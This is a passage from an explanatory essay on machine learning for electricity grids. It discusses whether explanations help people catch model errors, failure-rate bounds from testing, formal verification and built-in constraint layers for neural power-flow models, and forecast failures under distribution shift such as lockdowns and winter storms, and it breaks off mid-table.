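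*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate unreadable one, and that this gives designers a reason to build the readable one. That seems right, since an unused model helps no one, but it doesn't show that the clinicians' preference is wise. Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, also discusses aspirin but treats reliance on unexplained answers as a danger. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, finds the case against unreadable models compelling when the models act autonomously, but not for medical AI as a whole.

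The comparison with drugs fits some grid tasks better than others. No theory predicts exactly when a million households will turn on their air conditioning, so a load forecast is rather like a drug, and a long record of small errors is about the best evidence available. Power flow is more like bridge-building, because engineers know the laws involved and can expect a calculation to follow them. When they use a neural network to imitate that calculation, they gain speed but lose the explanation those laws provide. However, they can check the network's answer within moments using a conventional simulator based on those laws.

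### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Many people who ask for explanations hope they will help users notice when a model's reasoning is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. Each clinician reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They did the first two cases alone. In the next six they also saw a model's predictions, and for three of these cases the researchers had deliberately biased the model. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, were also shown explanations, which were heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

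| Help from the model | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
| --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The faults should have been easy to see. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. A heatmap for that model, shown in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, highlights bones instead of lungs. Another model associated body fat with heart failure, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such explanations and disregard the predictions.

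Explanations recovered only about 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could be anywhere from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so a real benefit is still possible. But explanations didn't solve the problem, even in a test designed to make it easy. The clinicians were answering a web survey, not treating real patients, so they may have taken less care than they would on a ward.

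Other medical experiments are no more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further improvement. The review rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias.

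*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more positive result, but its experiment included only cases in which the model's advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people agree with the model looks like an improvement, including an explanation that is merely persuasive.

Heatmaps and lists of important inputs are poor at detecting errors. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* notes that the inputs that contribute most to correct predictions may also contribute most to incorrect ones. On a hot evening, for example, temperature will come first in the explanation whether the forecast is good or bad.

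Perhaps people would do better with a model that is at least partly readable by design. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested one with 705 people. A concept bottleneck model first detects features that have names, such as a striped chest on a bird, and then combines them in a simple formula. Users can check whether the bird really has a striped chest, correct the feature if necessary and watch the prediction change. (The part that detects the features still uses a neural network, which nobody can read.)

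In one study, participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and in the other they told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and features | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and adjustable features | 83% | 83% |

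Most of the benefit came from the prediction itself, and the further gains from showing the features were too small to be statistically significant. The results on items the model got wrong are more relevant. With emails, people who saw only the prediction were right on 55 percent of these items, while people who also saw the features were right on 68 percent. That improvement is substantial but only just statistically significant, and people who saw the features still went wrong on about a third of the model's errors. With sparrows, Bogani and colleagues found no significant difference on the items the model got wrong.

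About a third of the people who could adjust the features never did. Those who did were 86 percent accurate on the sparrows, significantly better than with the prediction alone, but they may have been more motivated. The same comparison showed no benefit for emails, where it is harder to agree whether a feature such as time pressure is present.

None of these experiments involved grid operators, who have more training than online volunteers and can check a recommendation in a simulator. But a dispatcher with 15 minutes to relieve an overloaded line has less time to study an explanation than a clinician filling in a survey. The evidence so far gives little reason to treat an on-screen explanation as a safeguard.

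### Who needs to read the model?

Developers and independent reviewers benefit most from a readable model. They have weeks to study it before anyone uses it, and they can look for faults that testing won't reveal because the test data has the same faults. People found the asthma rule, the missing heart rates and the errors in New York's records this way. Post-hoc explanations can also help, as LIME did with the online posts, if people treat them as clues and test them. If SHAP indicates that a screening model doesn't use the flow on line B, an engineer can change that flow in a few hundred cases and check whether the model's output changes.

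Whether an auditor needs to be able to read the model depends on the question. If the question is whether the model uses a forbidden input, an auditor can see the answer directly in a readable model. An approximation of an unreadable model can't prove it, as the dispute over COMPAS shows. But an auditor who wants to know why a model cleared a particular outage often doesn't need to read it. If the utility has kept the model and its inputs, the auditor can rerun the case with 50 megawatts more on the line and see whether the answer changes.

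*The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML* (Tirupati and Fu, 2025), a presentation from ERCOT, calls for the grid operator's software to be reliable, reproducible, interpretable, trustworthy and traceable, partly for regulatory compliance and legal disputes. Good records are enough for reproducibility and traceability. Readability matters for responsibility mainly when an investigator has to decide whether a dispatcher should have recognised a bad recommendation. It is hard to blame a dispatcher for missing an error that nobody could have seen, so a utility that installs an unreadable model should expect to take more of the responsibility.

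Tested performance is enough for a demand forecast, because the utility soon finds out if the model is getting worse. It is also enough for a recommendation that a simulator checks before anyone acts on it. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues more generally that when a model only proposes candidates and something else verifies them, the reliability of the result depends on the verification.

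Scorzato makes exceptions for systems that must act too fast for an independent check and for tasks where knowing how much the model has missed is crucial. Closed-loop control can fall under the first exception, and screening falls under the second, because nobody checks the outages that the model clears. A utility can reduce this problem by running the full power flow calculation on a random sample of the cleared outages. If it checks 3,000 and finds no dangerous ones, it can be fairly confident that fewer than about one in a thousand cleared outages are dangerous, as long as future conditions resemble those in the sample. Scorzato argues that statistics alone can't justify such an assumption, and that the more complex a model is, the harder it is to judge whether its assumptions will hold.

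## Can a model's performance be guaranteed?

Checking 3,000 cleared outages at random gives a utility some assurance about a screening model, but not a proof. Claims about performance vary a lot in strength. Average accuracy, which is the share of test cases a model got right or the size of its typical error, describes only those cases. A statistical bound also covers untested cases, giving a failure rate that the model probably doesn't exceed as long as new cases come from the same source as the tested ones. A proof covers every input in a stated region, however unlikely, and involves no probability.

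A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A model that is right about 99.9 percent of outages may be wrong about the most dangerous one, and a controller proven to stay within every limit may still waste money.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model has made n decisions without a failure, and each decision had the same unknown chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, such a record would be remarkable luck. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would make the record less than 5 percent likely, so the largest value they can't rule out satisfies

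(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, after n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because it hasn't yet harmed anyone. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 10 percent.

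Grid operators would want much lower failure rates. For a model that makes a decision every five minutes, one failure in 100,000 decisions is about one a year. To show that the model fails less often than that, a utility needs about 300,000 decisions without a failure, which takes 2.9 years. If the model fails once during that time, the requirement rises to about 474,000 decisions, or four and a half years.

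The bound also applies only to the mix of decisions the model faced. If 100 of the 300,000 decisions came during emergencies, the clean record only bounds the failure rate in emergencies at about 3 percent. A model with a 1 percent failure rate in emergencies would have a better than one in three chance of making all 100 decisions without a failure.

Successive decisions aren't independent, either. On a calm night the grid changes little in five minutes, so a model that made the right decision will almost certainly be right again at the next one. If the 12 decisions in each hour count as only one independent trial, the 2.9 years become 34 years.

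In 1993, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the problem another way. If someone starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and then watches it run for a year without failing, the chance that it will run a second year without failing is only about even. If every failure rate seems equally likely at the start, the chance of n more successes after n successes is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over half.

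Aviation has much stricter requirements. Life-critical systems such as flight controls traditionally need a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing one copy of a system to the one-in-a-billion standard for ten-hour flights would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing each bug and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't make testing practical either. In one of their examples, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

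Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. Many grid tools seem to qualify. At a tenth of a second per case, a simulator gets through 300,000 cases in just over eight hours. But someone has to know the right answer to each case, and for optimal power flow that means running the slow calculation the model is supposed to replace. Simulated emergencies also bound the failure rate only for the kinds of emergency the simulator's designers thought of. (Conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set intervals with a stated coverage, gives a statistical guarantee too and depends on a similar assumption.)

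### How to prove a limit

Testing can't cover every possibility when a model has many inputs. *Closing the Loop* (Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues, 2022) points out that trying ten values for each of ten inputs takes ten billion runs. The paper adds that a test score doesn't show how a model will behave at points nobody has tried.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region. It is possible because a trained neural network is a fixed formula, even if nobody can interpret it. Most of the grid research on verification uses networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes its input through unchanged when the input is positive (the unit is "on") and outputs 0 otherwise (the unit is "off").

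Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose engineers need to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method, interval arithmetic, calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the formula could have. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and y can't exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit. Interval arithmetic adds the two units' maximums, which can't occur together because the first unit reaches 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, whereas the second needs both inputs to be 1.

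An exact method works through every combination of units on and off:

| First unit | Second unit | Formula for y | Highest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Off | On | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| On | On | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |

The true maximum is 1, so the exact method proves the limit of 1.5 and interval arithmetic doesn't.

Each extra unit doubles the number of combinations, and a network with 150 units has more than 10⁴⁵ of them. Nobody can list them all, so researchers turn the network into a problem for optimisation software. They give each unit a switch, b, that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between −1 and 1, its output a has to satisfy

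a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ b, a ≤ z + (1 − b)

Setting b to 1 forces a to equal z, and setting b to 0 forces a to be 0, which is how ReLU behaves. The software then searches for the input that gives the worst output, discarding any group of combinations that can't include a worse case than one it has already found. This technique, mixed-integer programming, gives exact answers but becomes much slower as networks grow.

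Newer verifiers start with an approximation that takes less computation. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two units in the example gives y ≤ x₁ + ½, which is at most 1.5. This bound is just tight enough here, but it wouldn't prove a limit of 1.2. To settle that limit, the verifier would have to split the problem into cases, with a unit on in one and off in the other, and bound each case separately until it either proved the limit or found an input that exceeds it. α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier, works this way. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, it is fast partly because graphics processors can bound many cases in parallel.

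Verification also needs a requirement that someone can write as a formula. It suits optimal power flow well because generators and lines have numerical limits. It doesn't suit load forecasting well, because no formula gives a city's actual future demand. Engineers could prove that a forecasting model never predicts negative demand, but not that its forecasts will be right.

### Worst cases on test grids

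In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Qu and colleagues were the first to calculate exact worst cases for neural networks that predict the cheapest generator settings. They used standard test grids, whose size engineers measure in buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. They used a common simplification that treats voltage as constant, and let each load vary independently between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum.

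For each grid they trained five networks of 150 hidden units on simulated cases. The table shows how far the networks' answers exceeded a generator's limits, averaged over the five:

| Grid | Maximum total load | Average violation in tests | Worst of 100,000 samples | Proved worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 39 buses | 6,254 MW | 0.7 MW | 52 MW | 271 MW |
| 57 buses | 1,251 MW | 0.2 MW | 4 MW | 24 MW |
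| 118 buses | 4,242 MW | 8 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW |
| 300 buses | 23,526 MW | 15 MW | 475 MW | 3,659 MW |

On the 118-bus grid, the average looks harmless, but the proved worst case is almost a quarter of the total load. The worst case found in 100,000 samples was only about a seventh of that. For line overloads on the same grid, the worst sample was 16 megawatts over the limit, while the proved worst case was 511 megawatts over. The result was better on the 57-bus grid, where a proof showed that no combination of loads in the region would make the networks overload a line.

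These calculations took an average of about five minutes on a laptop. It was harder to prove how far the networks' costs could exceed the true minimum, because the software had to solve the original optimisation problem at the same time. It didn't finish within three hours on the 162-bus and 300-bus grids.

The worst cases occurred at the edges of the region, which suggested training networks on a wider range of loads than they will meet in use. When Venzke and colleagues kept the same networks but narrowed the load range from 60–100 percent to 68–92 percent, all the worst cases on three of the grids fell to less than a fifth of their original size.

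Operators may never meet these worst cases. The region the proof covers includes evenings when one suburb uses 60 percent of its maximum and the next uses 100 percent, even though the same weather affects both. The proof doesn't show how likely such an evening is. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, argue that using worst cases to decide whether to adopt a model leads to overly pessimistic conclusions. That is a fair objection to the size of the figures, but engineers can exclude implausible combinations of loads and rerun the proof. If they test on samples instead, they can't recover a dangerous case that the samples missed.

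Later researchers tried to make the proofs faster and extend them to more realistic grids. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) translated grid problems into the standard form that modern verifiers use and combined many limits into a single check. *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) addressed larger grids. Costs followed the same pattern as violations. Klamkin and colleagues cite *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) for the finding that a model's costs can average less than 1 percent above the minimum but exceed it by more than 100 percent in the worst case.

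The full alternating-current equations, in which voltages vary, are much harder to verify because they are nonlinear. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues applied α,β-CROWN to these equations on grids of up to 793 buses in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025). One of their designs predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas then give the line flows and generator outputs. They trained one version of this network in the ordinary way and another with a penalty on the worst violation that a quick CROWN calculation couldn't rule out.

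The verifier answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the violation always stays below 20 percent. To find the lowest ceiling it could prove, they repeatedly halved the range of possible answers, with a time limit of 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 for the larger ones. These are the largest voltage violations, as a percentage of normal voltage:

| Grid | Ordinary training, tests | Ordinary training, proved ceiling | Training with penalty, tests | Training with penalty, proved ceiling |
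| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57 buses | 0% | 344% | 0% | 13% |
| 118 buses | 3% | 132% | 2% | 38% |
| 300 buses | 13% | 273% | 8% | 37% |
| 793 buses | 1% | 5,300% | 5% | 35% |

Unlike the 2020 figures, these ceilings aren't exact, and the true worst case lies somewhere between the test result and the ceiling. A ceiling of 5,300 percent is useless in practice. The penalty reduced it to 35 percent, but PJM's normal range for a 345-kilovolt line extends only 5 percent either side. Giraud and colleagues report that they verified all the operating limits, by which they mean that they calculated a ceiling for every type of violation. That isn't the same as proving that the network obeys every limit, and they proved full compliance in only a few cases, such as the line limits on the 57-bus grid.

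The penalty also lengthened training on the 793-bus grid from 20 hours to 28. It made the network's answers match demand less closely at individual buses, where the average error in real power rose from about 10 to 15 percent.

The other design predicts only some of the generators' settings and lets a conventional power flow solver calculate everything else. Supply then matches demand whenever the solver finds a solution. But the verifier can't compute bounds through the solver's repeated calculations, so the proofs cover only the network's outputs and not, for example, the line flows. This version is only 40 to 140 times faster than conventional optimal power flow, while the version that predicts every voltage is at least 6,780 times faster. Developers therefore have to choose between a model that satisfies the power flow equations and one they can verify more fully.

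Searching for bad cases can also be useful when it doesn't prove a limit on how bad they can get. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studied neural networks that decide which power lines to switch off when they might start wildfires. Conventional software takes more than 15 hours to find the best choice on a 118-bus grid, and operators have less than a day. The study searched for the loads and fire risks that would lead the neural network to cut off the most demand, assuming the control room then adjusted its generators as well as possible.

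The method always found worse cases than random sampling did, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst case, so the real one could be worse. A utility could therefore use such a result to reject a network but not to approve one.

### Building the limits in

In *Explainability, interpretability, & safety in ML for electric power systems*, Donti distinguishes between verifying that a model behaves well and enforcing good behaviour. Enforcement is often easier. If a model assigns 650 megawatts to a generator that can produce only 600, software can lower the figure to 600. But supply may then fall short of demand, so other generators have to make up the difference.

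A repair layer, a fixed calculation at the end of the network, can take care of both. The one that Klamkin and colleagues use moves every generator the same fraction of the way towards its maximum when the total is too low, or towards its minimum when it is too high. For a shortfall, the fraction is

η = (demand − proposed total) / (maximum total − proposed total)

Suppose the network proposes 500 and 300 megawatts from two generators that can each produce 600, and demand is 900. The shortfall is 100 megawatts and the spare capacity is 400, so η is a quarter. The first generator's output rises by a quarter of its spare 100 megawatts, to 525, and the second's by a quarter of its spare 300, to 375. The total is now 900, and neither generator exceeds its limit. This works however badly the network is trained, as long as the generators' combined capacity can meet demand.

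Line limits are harder to enforce, because each generator affects the flow on many lines. Klamkin and colleagues allow overloads in their calculation but add a large penalty to the cost when they occur. They then use duality, a property of optimisation problems, to check the cost of every answer. One neural network proposes a dispatch, meaning a set of generator outputs. A second produces a solution to a related problem, whose value can never exceed the lowest possible cost.

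If the proposed dispatch costs $1,005,000 and the second network's figure is $1,000,000, the dispatch is at most 0.5 percent more expensive than the best one, even though nobody has calculated it. If the gap is larger than the user allows, a conventional solver takes over. Because overloads count towards the cost, the check also catches any avoidable overload large enough to push the gap past that limit.

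Tests of this method covered 240,000 simulated cases for each of three grids. On the largest, with 9,241 buses, the combined system was about 925 times faster than the conventional solver while guaranteeing a cost within 1 percent of the minimum. With a guarantee of 0.5 percent, it was only 64 times faster because more cases went to the conventional solver.

The speed would matter little for a single decision, since the conventional solver needed only about 0.07 seconds of processor time per case, but it matters when a utility simulates thousands of possible days. The test also used a simplified, linear version of the grid. The full alternating-current equations lack convexity, the mathematical property that lets the gap shrink reliably to zero. Conventional solvers can't always guarantee the cheapest answer for those equations either.

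Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Optimization Learning*, describes models with such layers as "trustworthy by design". Some use a completion layer, in which the network predicts part of the answer and the grid's equations determine the rest. Donti gives the example of DC3, which completes the answer with a power flow solver and then adjusts it to respect equipment limits. In tests on a 57-bus grid, DC3 satisfied every constraint, while an ordinary neural network violated them. It took 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.95 for a conventional solver, and its costs were almost the same. These tests don't prove that DC3 will always satisfy the constraints, because the adjustment might fail on an untested case.

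Enforcement can also work for controllers that act repeatedly. In another method that Donti describes, engineers state how large the disturbances to a system could be, then calculate which actions would keep it stable under the worst of them. If a neural network proposes an action outside this set, the software replaces it with the nearest action in the set. The guarantee holds even for a network with random weights, because it comes from the calculation, not the training. The main drawback is the extra computation at each step, which matters most for fast controllers, the ones with the greatest need for a guarantee.

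Worst-case proofs matter more for closed-loop control, where there may be no time to check the model's output separately, than for recommendations that operators can check in a simulator before acting on them.

### What a proof leaves out

The proofs by Venzke and colleagues cover loads between 60 and 100 percent of their maximum. If one suburb reaches 103 percent on a record hot evening, the proofs no longer apply. But software can easily check whether each load is within the proved range and switch to a conventional solver if one is not.

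Changes to the grid's layout are more troublesome. Venzke and colleagues assumed that every line stays in service. When a line fails or is taken out for repairs, settings that were safe may overload other equipment. Operators therefore couldn't rely on the original proof after a line failed, when they would most want a guarantee. The 118-bus grid in the study has 186 lines, so covering the loss of any one of them could take 186 more proofs.

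A mathematically correct proof can also fail in practice if the grid model behind it contains errors. Suppose engineers prove that a neural network's recommended settings always keep line A at or below 1,150 megawatts after the loss of line B, assuming that half of B's power would shift to A. One evening the network recommends settings that put 850 megawatts on A and 600 on B, so the calculated flow on A after losing B is 850 + 0.5 × 600 = 1,150. If 55 percent of B's power actually shifts, A will carry 1,180 megawatts and exceed its emergency rating.

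A faulty meter has much the same effect. If A is carrying 880 megawatts but the operator's data shows 850, the proof applies to conditions that differ from those on the real grid. Conventional power flow software would make the same mistakes with the same data, so these mistakes are no reason to prefer it to a neural network. Engineers find such errors by comparing calculated flows with measured ones, and they still have to do so after verifying the neural network.

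## What happens when conditions differ from the training data?

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. If a proof about the model covers a stated range of demand, software can detect when demand leaves that range and the proof stops applying. Most models have only a test score, which comes with no stated range, so software can't check in the same way whether the score still applies.

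### Two kinds of shift

The simple formula 2,000 + 60 × (temperature − 20) might fit a city's demand on every evening on record, all of them between 20 and 35°C.

One kind of shift is a change in the inputs. On a 42°C evening, the formula predicts 3,320 megawatts. If nearly every air conditioner in the city is already on by 38°C, actual demand might be only 3,100 megawatts. The way people respond to heat hasn't changed, but no evening in the training data was hot enough to show demand levelling off.

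The other kind is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. On a lockdown evening with an ordinary temperature of 30°C, the formula predicts 2,600 megawatts, but the city uses 2,300 because offices and restaurants are closed.

The joint probability of the inputs x and the outcome y is P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x). A heatwave changes P(x), the distribution of the inputs, while a lockdown changes P(y | x), the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. Software can detect a heatwave before anyone uses the forecast by comparing tonight's temperature with the training data. It can't detect a lockdown from the inputs unless someone has added it as one, so the first sign is usually a run of bad forecasts.

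Developers often test a model on examples picked at random from the same records as the training data. This hides both kinds of shift, because the training and test data then have the same mix of weather and the same habits. Hourly data makes the test even easier. If a developer holds back a fifth of the hours at random, about 96 percent of them will have at least one neighbouring hour in the training data (1 − 0.2²). Demand changes little from one hour to the next, so a model can score well by filling in the gaps between known hours. It can't do this in a control room, where the hour after the one it has to predict hasn't happened yet.

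### The 2020 lockdowns

In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested the type of model that EDF, the main French electricity supplier, used as its lead forecasting tool. This type of model adds up separate curves for temperature, time of year and other inputs, much like the readable pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019. Its average error was 1.39 percent over the next six and a half months, but 4.83 percent in the first month of lockdown. The model kept predicting too much demand, partly because it had been fitted to normal weekdays and every day had come to resemble a Saturday.

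The 1.39 percent came from a proper test on later data rather than a random split, but it didn't indicate what would happen in March. Complexity wasn't the cause, since an engineer could have read every curve in the model.

Elsewhere, the pandemic's effect on forecasts was mixed. *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021) found that the grid operator's average error in northern Italy was about four times its normal level. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) reported that California's forecasts were 5.39 percent too high in April 2020, compared with 1.28 percent a year earlier, even after staff had adjusted the algorithms by hand. But *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) found a smaller mean error in California in early 2020 than in early 2019, though it described 2019 as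 an unusually bad year. The two California results cover different periods and may use different measures of error. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) concluded that the overall effect on US forecasts was limited, and by July 2020 they appeared more accurate than a year earlier.

### Extreme cold

Forecasters can learn from past winter storms, but each storm is different. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to the eastern United States just before Christmas, a combination forecasters had rarely seen. MRO's *Winter Storm Elliott report highlights reliability impact to electric and natural gas infrastructure*, a summary from one of NERC's regional partners, puts the average forecast error for 23 and 24 December at just below 10 percent, with most forecasts too low. It attributes the errors to inaccurate weather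 forecasts, changes in consumer behaviour and a lack of past data on extreme cold during a holiday weekend.

PJM expected demand of about 127,000 megawatts on 23 December 2022 and got about 136,000, the American Public Power Association reports. A forecast PJM made some days earlier was 14 percent too low, according to E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'*. Several operators in the southeast had to cut off customers who were using more than 5,400 megawatts in total. The main reason was lost generation rather than forecast errors. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) counts 90,500 megawatts of generation that was unexpectedly out of action at the worst moment. But an operator who expects less demand has less reason to line up spare power stations in advance.

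Texas had a different problem in the same storm. ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023) explains that a software update had made its forecasting models subtract the usual holiday drop in demand twice. Staff saw that the forecasts were obviously too low and switched to two backup models from outside vendors, whose forecasts were also too low, but by less. The weather forecasts kept changing as well. On 20 December, ERCOT forecast demand of 47,961 megawatts for Christmas morning, 21 percent below the actual 60,870. A dispatcher can't easily tell whether a bad forecast is caused by new behaviour, bad weather data or a bug.

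PJM's forecasts were too high during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) shows that on 22 January it forecast a record demand of 147,347 megawatts for 27 January, but demand during the storm peaked at 140,049. PJM still considers the forecast logical, since it started from the previous winter's record of 144,000 megawatts and added about 2,000 for growth and 2,000 for colder weather. But the effective temperature was 6°F warmer than forecast. Demand in Texas was also lower than first forecast, and ERCOT's *Post Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) mentions cloud cover as one reason.

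If the temperature forecast is wrong, the demand forecast will be wrong however good the load model is, but that isn't distribution shift. School and government closures, which also reduced demand during Fern, are a real shift because they lower demand at a given temperature. PJM has to publish its next-day forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., so no model can use those announcements in that forecast. PJM does sometimes have trouble with the model itself. Its *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists load modelling as a challenge during the season's first cold spell, in December 2025.

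Monthly averages hide such days. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) gives PJM's average error for January 2026 as 1.73 percent over all hours and 1.87 percent at daily peaks. Silverstein, an expert S&P Global interviewed after Elliott, called this kind of average "wholly inappropriate" because the size of the misses is what matters.

Some recent models remain accurate in unusual weather. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) tested two neural network designs on Texas demand in 2024 and 2025. The older design, an LSTM, had an average error of 2.20 percent overall and 4.30 percent during extreme events. The newer one, a transformer, had average errors of 1.41 and 1.30 percent. In California, *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) found that the average error was only 3.4 percent higher than usual when temperatures exceeded 30°C. Temperature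 accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in errors (a correlation of 0.16).

These results show that a complex model doesn't have to get much worse in a heatwave or a cold snap, but they don't cover anything like the Texas freeze of February 2021, when ERCOT had to cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) reports that a plain LSTM's 90 percent prediction intervals contained the actual demand only 58.3 percent of the time in that storm. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) found that three early AI weather models and a conventional one also struggled to predict the storm's lowest wind chill in one Texas city. One AI model was sometimes off by more than 40°C, but the other two had much smaller errors than the conventional model for much of the storm.

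### When the network changes

A grid's layout changes far more often than its climate. *Power Grid Behavioral Patterns and Risks of Generalization in Applied Machine Learning* (Li, Drgona and colleagues, 2023) examined one day of records from a real US utility with about 17,000 lines. Lines went in or out of service 137 times, about once every ten minutes, and generators switched on or off more than 300 times. Total demand stayed within 8 percent of its average, but almost every half-hour was the peak for some individual loads.

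The researchers then tested programs that watch grid measurements for faults, using simulated measurements based on real demand records. They gave some programs data from ten network layouts and tested them on three new ones. Several programs raised false alarms when the layout changed, and those that had learned what normal data looks like did worse the more a new layout differed from the old ones. A method that takes the layout into account avoided the problem. (Two of the researchers had helped develop it.)

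PFΔ is a public test of this weakness, with 859,800 solved power flow cases on six grids. Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025), in *PFΔ*, varied demand, generator settings and layout together. They then tested three graph neural networks, which pass information along the connections of the grid and therefore receive its layout as an input. Power flow has to balance at every bus, so they measured how far each model's answer was from balancing. These are the average errors of the most accurate model, CANOS-PF, on a 118-bus grid:

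| Training cases | Intact grid | One outage | Two outages | At the voltage limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 54,000, intact grid only | 0.027 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 54,000, half with one outage | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 0.75 |
| 54,000, with none, one or two outages | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.72 |
| 18,000, with none, one or two outages | 0.090 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| 54,000, only at or near the voltage limit | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

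One unit on this grid is normally 100 megavolt-amperes, so an error of 0.70 means that the power entering and leaving an average bus differs by roughly 70 megawatts. The model trained only on the intact grid was 26 times less accurate after a single outage, so it would be useless for contingency analysis, which consists entirely of simulating outages. Adding outages to the training data removed most of the error, and variety mattered more than quantity. Even with a third as many cases, the model trained with outages was about six times more accurate than the intact-grid model after one outage and four times more accurate after two.

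Every version did badly on the cases in the last column, in which the grid can't carry any more demand without its voltage collapsing. Training only on such cases halved the error but made the model more than ten times worse on an ordinary day.

Errors were even larger on entirely different grids. The version trained on a mixture of outages had an average error of 1.7 on a 57-bus grid and 23 on a 500-bus grid. When a conventional solver found an answer, its errors were around a millionth of a unit on the smaller grids. Starting from a standard guess, it found an answer in 95 percent of cases on the 57-bus grid but only 43 percent on the 500-bus grid. Operators can usually start from a recent solution, which makes failure less likely.

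### Ten days of memory

ERCOT retrains two of its forecasting tools every day. One predicts how much energy remains in the grid's batteries, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers such as cryptocurrency mines that can quickly change how much power they use. Each tool trains on only the past 240 hours of data. This keeps it up to date, but the data cover each hour of the day just ten times and include only two to four weekend days. When the first cold snap of each winter arrives, the training data contain no examples of one.

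ERCOT's 2025 review gives the average errors for a typical week:

| Forecast | Whole week | Morning (three hours) | Evening (three hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
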